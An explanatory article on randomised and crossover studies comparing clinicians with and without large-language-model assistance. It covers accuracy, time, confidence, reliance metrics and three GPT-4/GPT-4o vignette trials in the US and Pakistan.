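# Controlled studies of clinicians with and without language-model assistance: accuracy, speed and confidence

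## How the studies are built and what they measure

Large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. Doctors and nurses can consult them much as they would a textbook or a colleague. Controlled studies of this use compare clinicians who have an LLM's help with clinicians of the same kind who do not, and measure each group's accuracy, speed and confidence in its answers. Most of these studies test clinicians on written patient cases, called vignettes, but some take place in working clinics.

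A model's examination score is not enough to show whether the model is worth consulting. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 got 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice dermatology questions right. But someone had already written those questions, with the relevant facts included and one correct option among the choices. A clinician with a chatbot has to notice that there is something to ask, decide what to type, judge whether the reply is believable and then act, and any of these steps can go wrong.

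A model's examination score also counts questions that the clinician would have answered correctly alone. If a doctor and a model each score 80% and miss the same questions, the doctor gains nothing from the model. If they miss different questions, the doctor could in principle reach 100%, but only by knowing each time which of the two is right. The model's score is 80% in both cases. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf made a similar complaint about research on earlier diagnostic software in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), because most studies tested the computer without the clinicians who would use it.

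### Designs

The simplest way to study clinicians working with a model is a randomised trial with parallel arms. Researchers randomly assign each participant to an assisted arm, which gets the LLM, or a control arm, which does not, and both arms work through the same cases under the same time limit. Randomisation spreads skill and experience roughly evenly between the arms, leaving access to the model as the difference. Researchers can improve the balance by randomising junior and senior doctors separately. A doctor in the assisted arm may ignore the chatbot or ask it the wrong thing, but the trial normally counts that doctor's answers with the rest, because a hospital that buys a chatbot will have such doctors too. A parallel-arm trial cannot show how the model affected any single answer, since nobody knows what that doctor would have written without it.

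In a crossover trial, each clinician works on some cases with assistance and others without it, in random order. Each participant serves as their own control, so an unusually good or careless doctor affects both sides equally and the trial needs fewer people. Cook and colleagues (2014) used a crossover before LLMs existed in their present form: 59 practising clinicians each answered questions on two scenarios, and the researchers compared a new web-based reference with other web resources on accuracy, time and confidence. A doctor who has just watched a model lay out a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) may do the same on the next, unaided case, and this carry-over would make the assistance look less useful than it was.

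In another design, known in psychology as a judge-advisor system, the same clinician answers a case, sees the model's advice, and may then revise the answer. This shows which answers changed after the advice and in which direction, which a comparison of separate groups cannot show. The design can overstate the model's benefit, because the second answer comes after more time with the case and a doctor might catch a slip on a second reading without any advice. It can also understate the benefit, because people who have committed themselves to an answer tend to stick to it. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) found that clinicians working with AMIE, a diagnostic LLM from Google, anchored on their own first list, and suggested that the two-stage procedure might have made this worse. A doctor who opens the chatbot before forming a view may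 behave differently.

This design nevertheless dominates research on how people use AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed the right advice and rejected the wrong advice. Twenty recorded participants' answers before showing them the advice, and four, including some of those twenty, showed the advice from the start. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers as participants, so the general literature on reliance is weak evidence of how experienced physicians handle cases in their own field.

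In planted-error experiments, researchers decide beforehand which suggestions will be right and which wrong. A real and fairly accurate model rarely gives bad advice, so a study using one might need hundreds of cases to collect a handful of errors. These experiments usually study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgment. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the user misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where the user follows a wrong recommendation.

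Their own experiment is a good example of the type. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have had. In three scenarios the software gave a correct alert about that drug. In another three it gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false one about a safe drug. The remaining three had no alerts. The students had a drug reference in all nine scenarios, and had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the reference. They missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with faulty ones. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios with false alerts, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

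The scenarios without alerts provide a baseline. The students missed 77.8% of the errors when the software was faulty, but they missed almost half with no software to mislead them, so only the difference, 28.7 percentage points, can be attributed to the faulty software. The psychologist Linda Skitka had made the same comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 undergraduates on a flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that failed to announce six of 100 events. They missed 2.44 of the six on average, while the students without the aid missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the others. An aid can therefore make people worse wherever it fails and still improve their performance overall, but a study that measures only the planted errors can't detect the overall improvement.

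How well such numbers apply to practice depends on how often real advice is wrong, and in these experiments the experimenter chose the error rate. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern about an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions, where 12 of the 40 suggestions that counted were wrong. The setting may also matter, because complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). A quiet session with one vignette at a time would then be a fairly mild test. However, Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of their students and gave them harder scenarios, and neither change made a significant difference to the errors.

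Randomising individual patients is hard in a working clinic. A doctor who has read the model's advice on one patient with chest pain will remember it when seeing the next, who may be in the control arm. A cluster-randomised trial therefore assigns whole groups to an arm, such as all the patients of one clinician or all the clinicians in one clinic. This keeps the arms separate and lets researchers study ordinary work with real patients, but the trial has far fewer independent units than patients.

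### What the control group has

In some studies, clinicians in the control condition work from memory. In others, they can use conventional resources, meaning the reference works and web search they would normally use, but not an LLM. This choice can greatly change the result. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*) found that clinicians answered 29% of a set of clinical questions correctly from memory and 50% after using an online search system. If an LLM had brought the same clinicians to 52%, the gain would be 23 points compared with memory but only two compared with search.

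Both comparisons are valid. Comparing assisted clinicians with clinicians working from memory estimates what the advice adds to a clinician's own knowledge, which suits a study of how people respond to advice. Comparing them with clinicians who can look things up is the relevant test for a hospital deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, because its doctors already have a search engine and usually a subscription to a medical reference. In trials of this second kind, the assisted group normally keeps its conventional resources too, so the trial measures the LLM as an addition to them, not a replacement. Studies that record an answer before and after advice often compare with memory alone, so a large gain in one of them is not directly comparable with a small gain in a trial whose control group could look things up.

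Participants always know whether they have access to a chatbot. Those in the control group may try less hard, or harder, if they feel disadvantaged. The better trials don't tell graders which participants had access.

### Accuracy, time, confidence and harm

Participants in diagnostic studies usually give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is ranked first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first three. A model that reminds a doctor of a forgotten possibility may raise top-3 accuracy without changing the first choice, and so perhaps without changing the treatment. The reminder may still matter to the patient if it leads the doctor to order a test they would not otherwise have thought of, but vignettes end before that point.

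When clinicians explain their reasoning in free text, researchers use a rubric score, which is the percentage of points that blinded graders award an answer against a fixed marking scheme. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), for example, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. A rubric picks up differences that marking answers only as right or wrong would miss. But a higher score may mean only that the assisted doctors listed slightly more of the findings against a diagnosis they would have rejected anyway, so a gain of two percentage points does not mean two more patients in every hundred with the correct diagnosis.

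Time per case is measured from opening the case to submitting the answer. Studies often report medians because a few very slow cases can raise the average. A time saving means little unless accuracy held up. The rules of the session also matter, because participants who have one hour and more cases than they can finish may use the time they save to start the next case or to improve their current answer. When clinicians must answer alone before seeing the model's advice, their time with advice includes their time without it, so the study cannot show that the model makes anyone faster.

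For confidence, researchers ask clinicians how sure they are of an answer, ideally as a percentage. They can then compare the average with the share of answers that are correct:

Overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers correct

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a group that is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A negative result means underconfidence. A rise in confidence is not a bad sign in itself, because accuracy may rise more. If assistance raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and confidence from 80% to 85%, overconfidence falls from 10 points to 5. If confidence rises by the same amount but accuracy stays at 70%, overconfidence grows to 15 points.

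Calibration requires more than a small average gap between confidence and accuracy. Clinicians are well calibrated if about 60% of the answers they gave with 60% confidence are right, and about 90% of those they gave with 90% confidence. A doctor who reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them has no overconfidence by the formula, but the stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. Some studies record confidence in words, such as "confident" or "very confident". These ratings can show whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but someone must assign each word a percentage before the ratings can be used in the formula.

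Some studies have experts judge the likelihood of harm, meaning how likely an answer would be to injure the patient if somebody acted on it, and sometimes how severe the injury would be. They do this because an assisted group could make fewer errors in total but more lethal ones, and its accuracy score would still improve. The studies use different scales. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, a clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors in the scenarios as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

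### Measures of reliance

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. The obvious way to measure them is to look at the cases where the advice was wrong and count how many final answers were wrong too, and then do the reverse for the cases where it was right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, pointed out what this misses. If a doctor and a model make the same mistake independently, the doctor has not relied on anything; the model only confirmed what the doctor already thought. They proposed to record a first answer and to count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Two ratios come out of this:

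Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases first wrong, advice right, final answer right ÷ all cases first wrong, advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases first right, advice wrong, final answer right ÷ all cases first right, advice wrong

RAIR is the share of wrong initial answers that the clinician corrected when the advice was right, and RSR is the share of right initial answers that the clinician kept when the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Chanda and colleagues, who applied the two ratios to dermatologists, note that automation bias would appear as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero.

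In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, clinicians' first answers are right on 70 and wrong on 30. The language model's advice is right on 20 of the 30 cases they got wrong, and they correct their answers on 13 of those 20. The advice is wrong on 10 of the 70 cases they got right, and they change 4 of those 10 answers from right to wrong. The example assumes that nothing changes when the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong.

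| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 |

Final accuracy is 70 + 13 − 4 = 79%. RAIR is 13/20, or 65%, and RSR is 6/10, or 60%. The simpler count gives different rates for the same clinicians. The advice was wrong on 20 cases and the final answer was wrong on 14 of those, which looks like 70% overreliance, but in 10 of the 14 the clinicians had been wrong before they saw any advice. RSR includes only the 10 cases where they were right at first and the advice was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer in 4 of these, or 40%. Underreliance is 7 in 80, or about 9%, on the simpler count, and 7 in 20, or 35%, if only cases where the clinicians were wrong at first and the advice was right are included. In the review by Raees and Papangelis,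 ten of the 22 experiments used the simpler count and ten used RAIR and RSR, so one has to check which is meant before comparing two papers that both report "overreliance".

The example also shows that accuracy depends on more than these ratios. Final accuracy equals first accuracy, plus RAIR times the share of cases where only the advice was right, minus (1 − RSR) times the share where only the clinician was right. In the example, this is 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.79. Suppose the same clinicians used a worse model, one that was right on 10 of their wrong answers and wrong on 20 of their right ones. With the same RAIR and RSR, their accuracy would be 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.685, lower than the 0.70 they reached without help. A gain in one study therefore depends on both the clinicians and the model, and a newer model can change it even if the clinicians' habits stay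 the same.

The advice in the table was right on 60 + 20 = 80 cases, so clinicians who copied it every time would have scored 80%, one point more than they did using their own judgment. Their RAIR would have been 100% and their RSR zero, which is the pattern of automation bias. Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The clinicians in the example don't meet that definition, although advice raised their accuracy by nine points. They would have reached 90% if they had perfectly distinguished right advice from wrong.

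Whether to blame clinicians for abandoning a right answer on a machine's advice depends on whether they could have known better. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if the machine's errors are random and nothing in the case reveals them, the most accurate policy is always to follow whichever of person and machine is right more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance has no proper statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter. It then compares people's performance with what a rational decision-maker would achieve with the same information. This seems a fair objection to reading a low RSR as plain negligence. RSR is still worth measuring in medicine,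 because a machine that leads a clinician to abandon a right answer has caused a harm, and patients and courts may not regard that harm as cancelled by a correction in another case.

Both ratios are calculated from small parts of the data. In the example, RSR depends on 10 of the 100 cases, so one more correct answer changed to a wrong one would lower it from 60% to 50%. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, but the physician had been right and the model wrong in only 48 of them.

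### Why 250 cases are not 250 observations

Trials on vignettes often report their size as the number of cases completed. If 50 doctors complete five cases each, the 250 answers carry less information than 250 answers from 250 different doctors would. Because doctors differ in diagnostic skill, a doctor's performance on some cases partly predicts their performance on the others.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strong this effect is. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between doctors, as opposed to differences among one doctor's own answers. With m cases per doctor, the design effect is

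Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be worth as much. For five cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and 250 answers are worth about 179. At a correlation of zero they would be worth the full 250. At a correlation of one, where each doctor scores the same on every case, they would be worth 50, the number of doctors. Goh and colleagues planned their trial for correlations between 0.05 and 0.15, which for five cases each corresponds to between 208 and 156 independent answers.

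A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. Its width grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.4 should make the interval about 18% wider than it would be if clustering were ignored. An analysis that ignores clustering will therefore report a difference too often.

The loss of effective sample size can be much larger in clinic trials, because each clinician sees many patients. Twenty clinicians with 50 patients each make 1,000 patients, and at the same correlation of 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The effective sample is then about 169, smaller than in the vignette study with a quarter as many cases. Recruiting more clinicians helps much more than recruiting more patients per clinician, which soon adds very little. The formula applies when all of a clinician's cases are in the same arm.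 In a crossover, or when the same clinician answers before and after advice, stable differences between clinicians largely cancel out, which is much of the appeal of those designs.

Responses are clustered by case as well as by doctor. If all 50 doctors answer the same six vignettes, the trial has sampled only six clinical problems, and a language model that is good at those six will look good in general. Statistical models can allow for some vignettes being harder than others, but they cannot make up for diseases the trial did not include.

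### Diagnostic software and online search

Clinicians had computer help long before LLMs, and researchers tested it with the same designs. The trial by Friedman and colleagues, which ran from 1995 to 1998, tested two diagnostic programs at three American academic medical centres that had developed neither of them. ILIAD calculated probabilities for 920 diseases, and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) rated the links between findings and 623 diseases on five-point scales. Users entered a patient's findings and got a ranked list of diagnoses. The 216 participants were split equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. After some training, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases drawn from real patients, first alone and then with one of the programs, and wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses each time.

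The correct diagnosis was on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before they consulted the program and 45.4% afterwards, a net gain of 115 cases. Participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases, about 20% of those where they had missed it, and dropped it in 117, about 15% of those where they had initially listed it. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from these counts alone, because the counts don't show how often the program's own list contained the correct diagnosis.

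Students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than ILIAD. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial of diagnostic support in general practice, reports the earlier result excluding students as a rise from 46.4% to 50.8%. No group reviewed its cases a second time without the software, so part of this modest gain may come from reconsidering the cases.

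Online search did better, at least in the experiment by Westbrook and colleagues. They gave eight clinical questions to 75 Australian clinicians (26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 clinical nurse consultants) in a university computer laboratory. One question asked whether evidence supports inserting ear tubes in a child with normal hearing. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* reports that the participants averaged 17 years of clinical experience and had 80 minutes to answer all eight questions, which came in random order. They answered each question before and after using the search system, which made 600 answers in all.

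Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% after clinicians searched. In 33% of cases the answer changed from wrong to right, and in 7% it changed from right to wrong. Another 40% stayed wrong and 21% stayed right. These shares put the final figure at 54%, not 50%, so the two sets of numbers cannot come from exactly the same answers. By these shares, clinicians who began with the right answer lost it about a quarter of the time. Family practitioners started at 41% correct, hospital doctors at 35% and nurses at 17%, but after searching there was no significant difference between them.

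Other studies of search were less encouraging. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes an experiment by McKibbon and colleagues in which 23 physicians used any sources they liked and spent an average of 13 minutes on each question. Their correct answers rose from 18 to 19 out of 46. *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* tested 33 residents with Google and allowed them to say that they were unsure. Correct answers rose from 32% to 59%, unsure ones fell from 40% to 8%, and wrong ones rose from 28% to 33%. The study concluded that the internet had given the residents a false sense of security. That is a little harsh, because the share of their definite answers that was wrong fell from 47% to 36%. But they gave definite answers far more often, and a doctor who is sure of a wrong answer is probably less likely to ask a colleague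 than one who is unsure.

A companion paper from Westbrook's group, *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making* (2005), measured clinicians' confidence. Before searching, clinicians with a right answer were more often confident or very confident in it (56%) than those with a wrong one (34%). After searching, more than half of those who persisted with a wrong answer said they were confident or very confident in the evidence they had found. Clinicians who had not known the answer beforehand were just as confident in evidence that led them to a wrong answer as in evidence that led them to a right one.

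## Trials of chatbot access in general medicine: accuracy and time

In three randomised trials in general medicine, one group of doctors could use a general-purpose chatbot and another could not, while both could look things up as they normally would. All three trials used written cases, and the main outcome was a rubric score given by blinded graders. Average scores were 2, 6.5 and 27.5 percentage points higher with the chatbot, a wide spread for trials of such similar design.

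### Diagnosis with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran the earliest of the three trials between 29 November and 29 December 2023. They recruited 50 doctors by email from three American academic centres (Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Virginia). Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their specialist training, and 24 were residents, who have not. Forty-four worked in internal medicine, and the median time in practice was three years. All the doctors could use conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a subscription reference work for clinicians, and half could also use GPT-4 through the paid version of ChatGPT. The doctors with GPT-4 got no training in writing prompts and did not have to use it, but all 22 whose transcripts survived did.

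The cases came from a set of 105 used in a 1994 comparison of four diagnostic programs. They describe real patients and have never been released publicly, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four physicians chose six cases that covered a range of problems, leaving out simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give the answer away, such as changing "livedo reticularis" to a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. The participating doctors had an hour, received the cases in random order and were told to prioritize the quality of their answers over finishing all six.

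Graders gave one point for each of up to three plausible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, they gave up to two points for the findings supporting it and up to two for the findings against it. The best final diagnosis earned two points, and a plausible but less exact one earned one. Since the total was roughly 20 points, the score mostly reflects how well a doctor sets out the reasoning.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). The odds of getting the final diagnosis at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.0 includes no effect.

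Goh and colleagues planned their trial to have a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points. The top of their interval is also 8, so the result is evidence against a benefit larger than that, but much weaker evidence against a smaller one. *Augmentation or erosion?* also concludes that the trial excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a trial of this size would detect a true gain of 4 points only about one time in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 200 doctors. The published conclusion that access to the model "did not improve" performance is therefore stronger than the data allow. A fair reading is that the trial found no clear effect and could easily have missed a useful one.

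Doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, against 565 for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was −82 seconds, with an interval from −195 to 31, which is compatible with anything from a saving of more than three minutes per case to a loss of about half a minute.

### Management decisions with GPT-4

Much the same team ran a second trial from 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024, overlapping with the first. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) studied management rather than diagnosis. Management means choosing tests and treatments based on the patient's wishes and circumstances, and its questions often have several defensible answers. In the paper's example, a two-centimetre lung nodule is found by chance in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come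 back, and repeat scans may be best for someone with a short life expectancy.

The researchers randomised 92 doctors (67 attendings and 25 residents) from the same three institutions to use either GPT-4 plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The doctors got basic instruction in using the system and had a proctor on hand for technical help. The five cases were adapted from material in a medical podcast, *Core IM*. Doctors worked through each case in stages, answering the questions at one stage before seeing the next piece of information, and could not go back. In one case, a 72-year-old developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after a gallbladder operation. That case was worth 23 points, divided among the first tests, the decision about anticoagulants and the plan for monitoring after discharge.

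One member of the study team, two generalists and two subspecialists agreed on the marking scheme for each case. The scheme gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, so a doctor would have to be extraordinarily thorough to approach 100%. According to the paper, a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for the control group, an adjusted difference of 6.5 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). But they took longer, at 802 seconds per case compared with 690, an adjusted difference of 119 seconds (interval 17 to 221). In an hour, the 46 doctors with GPT-4 completed 178 cases in total, and the 46 in the control group completed 197.

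Spending longer on a case might itself have raised scores, so the researchers checked this after the fact. Across both arms, each extra minute was associated with a score about 0.6 points higher, so two extra minutes would account for a little over one point. When they adjusted for time, 5.4 points of the difference remained (1.7 to 9.0), so extra time explains only a small part of the gain.

Answer length matters more. Longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points per 100 characters, and adjusting for length cut the difference between the groups to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). If that rate holds throughout, the 2.8-point reduction implies that doctors with GPT-4 wrote roughly 900 more characters per case, or a long paragraph.

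The interpretation of the adjusted result depends on why the doctors with the chatbot wrote longer answers. If the chatbot reminded a doctor to check the patient's kidney function before choosing a drug, and the doctor wrote that down, the longer answer was a better one, and adjusting for length removes a real benefit. If the doctor copied in a paragraph of general advice, some of which happened to match the marking scheme, the extra points reflect thoroughness on paper and should be removed. Both probably happened. The 3.7 points are not a corrected estimate of the true effect, because having the chatbot affected both time and length, and statistical adjustment cannot separate the useful effects from the useless ones. The paper suggests adding a group of doctors who are prompted to pause and reconsider but have no LLM, which would at least separate the effect of the model's content from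 that of slowing down.

The marking scheme makes the problem worse because it deducts nothing for wrong answers. A doctor who lists ten actions, seven of them sensible, scores the same as one who lists only the seven. LLMs tend to produce long lists, so the scheme favours them. The panels did cap the points for each question, which limits how much padding can help, and many licensing examinations also give credit without deducting marks. But in a hospital, unnecessary tests use up resources and a wrong drug can harm the patient.

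The harm ratings are the only check on this. One blinded physician from the study team rated how likely each response was to harm the patient and how badly. In the assisted arm, 8.5% of responses carried a medium likelihood of harm and 4.2% a high one, compared with 11.4% and 2.9% in the control arm. Severe harm, a category that included death, was possible in 7.7% of assisted responses and 7.5% of control responses, so the higher scores did not come with a fall in severe harm. These figures are evidence against a large increase in dangerous advice, but they come from a single rater in an exploratory analysis, so the rise in the high-likelihood category could be noise or could be real.

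### Diagnosis with GPT-4o in Pakistan

The third trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), found a far larger effect. Between 17 December 2024 and 17 May 2025, the researchers randomised 60 licensed doctors from several Pakistani institutions, of whom 58 finished. The assisted group had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4, as well as conventional resources. Participants had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Akhtar (2025) registered the scoring plan as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. The plan is nearly identical to that of the American diagnosis trial, and the researchers likewise designed their trial to detect a difference of 8 points.

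Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Time per case hardly differed, at 604 seconds with the model and 635 without. The adjusted difference was −6 seconds, and the interval of −68 to 55 rules out a saving of much more than a minute.

The word "trained" in the title applies to doctors in both arms. The trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), lists at least ten hours of instruction as a condition of taking part, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating the output. A later LUMS news item gives the course length as 20 hours. The control group could use anything except LLMs. The registry entry mentions PubMed, the main index of medical research papers, and Google without its AI Overviews. Excluding these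 search summaries was sensible because they would have given the control group a language model too.

The trial therefore measures the effect of access to GPT-4o on doctors already trained to use it, not the effect of the training. The published abstract says the result underlines the need for AI education, and LUMS says it suggests that access alone is not enough. Both may be right, but this trial cannot show it because every doctor took the course. Showing it would require comparing trained and untrained doctors, each with and without the model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a later trial by the Pakistani researchers, used planted errors to examine whether such training protects doctors from wrong advice.

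Training both arms could even have widened the gap between them. Doctors who sign up for a long course on chatbots are probably keener on them than most, so some in the control group may have lost interest when they had to work without the tool they had just learned to use. But the control doctors spent slightly longer on each case than the assisted ones, which suggests they were still trying.

### Why the gains differ so much

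| | Diagnosis, US | Management, US | Diagnosis, Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Doctors analysed | 50 | 92 | 58 |
| Training in LLM use | None in prompting | Basic instruction | At least 10 hours, both arms |
| Control score | 74% (median) | 35.7% (mean) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Assisted score | 76% (median) | 43.0% (mean) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted gain, in points | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) | 27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
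| Adjusted time per case, in seconds | −82 (−195 to 31) | +119 (17 to 221) | −6 (−68 to 55) |

The two American results may not differ. The 6.5-point gain in one trial lies inside the interval of the trial that found a gain of 2. If the two rubrics are treated as the same scale, which is a simplification, the gains differ by 4.5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 12. Citing these trials as proof that chatbots help with management but not with diagnosis makes the common mistake of treating a significant result and a non-significant one as contradictory.

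If the difference is real, most of the usual explanations don't apply, because the two trials used the same model in the same months, recruited from the same hospitals, allowed the same conventional resources and gave little or no training. The main thing that changed was the task. The management rubrics may have left more room to improve, since the control group in that trial earned about a third of the available points, whereas the control group in the diagnosis trial earned about three quarters. This may be a better explanation than the idea that diagnosis usually has a single right answer, which a good internist will often reach alone, while a management plan has many parts and a chatbot can supply the forgotten ones. The management trial provides evidence against that idea, because the doctors with GPT-4 gained 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0) on questions that asked for diagnostic decisions,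 compared with 6.1 on questions about management.

There must be a different explanation for the Pakistani result. It is 25.5 points higher than the result of the American diagnosis trial, a gap far too large to be due to chance, and the two trials used nearly the same tasks and scoring.

The doctors' starting level explains part of the difference in gains between the two trials, because people who start lower have more to gain from the same advice. The Pakistani control group scored 42.6% and the American one 74%. Different graders or harder cases could account for some of that gap, and one figure is a mean and the other a median. Still, the Pakistani doctors with GPT-4o scored about as high as the American doctors without any model. The Pakistani sample may also have been less experienced, because the registry entry allowed doctors with provisional registration.

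A low starting level cannot fully explain the difference. GPT-4o working alone scored about 39 points above the Pakistani control group, and the doctors who used it gained 27.5 points, or 70% of that gap. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the American control group, and the doctors who used it gained 2 points, about an eighth of the gap. If the Americans had also closed 70% of their gap, they would have gained about 11 points, which is outside the interval for their actual gain. This comparison is rough because the interval for the 16-point gap runs from 2 to 30, but it suggests that the Pakistani doctors had more to gain from the model and also realized a larger share of that potential gain.

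Training is one possible reason. Ten or more hours of practice should teach a doctor to enter the whole case instead of a few search terms, and to ask for evidence against a diagnosis. The American data support this only weakly. Doctors who already used ChatGPT more than once a month gained 5 points from access and the rest lost half a point, but the intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap almost completely. Another possible reason is that doctors who are less sure of their own answer may defer more readily to a confident reply, whether or not they have been trained. The explanations offered for the small American effect include poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions that contradicted it, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that nobody has tested these explanations.

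The control group's resources may also have mattered. At an American academic hospital, "conventional resources" means UpToDate, which summarises the evidence on a condition for doctors. The Pakistani doctors were not barred from using it, but the registry entry names PubMed and Google, and a doctor without a subscription would have had to piece an answer together from research papers and web pages. If so, part of the 27.5-point difference came from having any good summary to hand, and a hospital that already pays for a reference work should expect a smaller benefit.

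The newer model is the least convincing explanation for the larger gain in the Pakistani trial. GPT-4o alone scored about 83% in that trial, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% in the American one. The cases and graders may have differed, so these scores do not show that GPT-4o was worse, but they give no reason to think it was better.

Separating these explanations requires testing doctors from different health systems in the same trial. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* describes such a trial, which randomised 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands to work on standardised vignettes with or without GPT-4o. Access to the model significantly improved performance. This makes it unlikely that the benefit in Pakistan was peculiar to that setting, though it does not explain its size. On present evidence, a low starting level combined with greater uptake of the advice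 seems the most likely explanation for the 27.5-point benefit. Training may plausibly have contributed too, but this is unproven.

### Why time rises in some trials and falls in others

The two American trials differ more clearly on time than on accuracy. Doctors with chatbot access were an estimated 82 seconds faster in one trial and 119 seconds slower in the other, a gap of 201 seconds with an interval from roughly 50 to 350. The doctors and the model were much the same in both trials, so the gap is probably due to differences in the tasks.

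A chatbot saves a doctor some searching and thinking, but it also adds work, because the doctor has to describe the case, read the reply, decide whether to believe it and perhaps ask again. In the diagnosis trial, doctors had the whole case from the start, so one prompt could cover it. In the management trial, they received the case in stages, and a doctor who wanted advice at each stage had to enter the new information and read a new reply each time. The longer answers also took time to write. The researchers suggest a more favourable explanation, that consulting the model acted as a "time out" in which doctors thought harder about the patient. They observed that doctors with GPT-4 more often showed empathy towards patients and colleagues in difficult situations. They also note that older diagnostic programs slowed doctors down.

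The rules of the session also make the time results harder to interpret. All the American participants had a fixed hour and were told to favour quality over quantity, so some may have used the time they saved to improve their answers. Doctors in a busy clinic might instead move on to the next patient.

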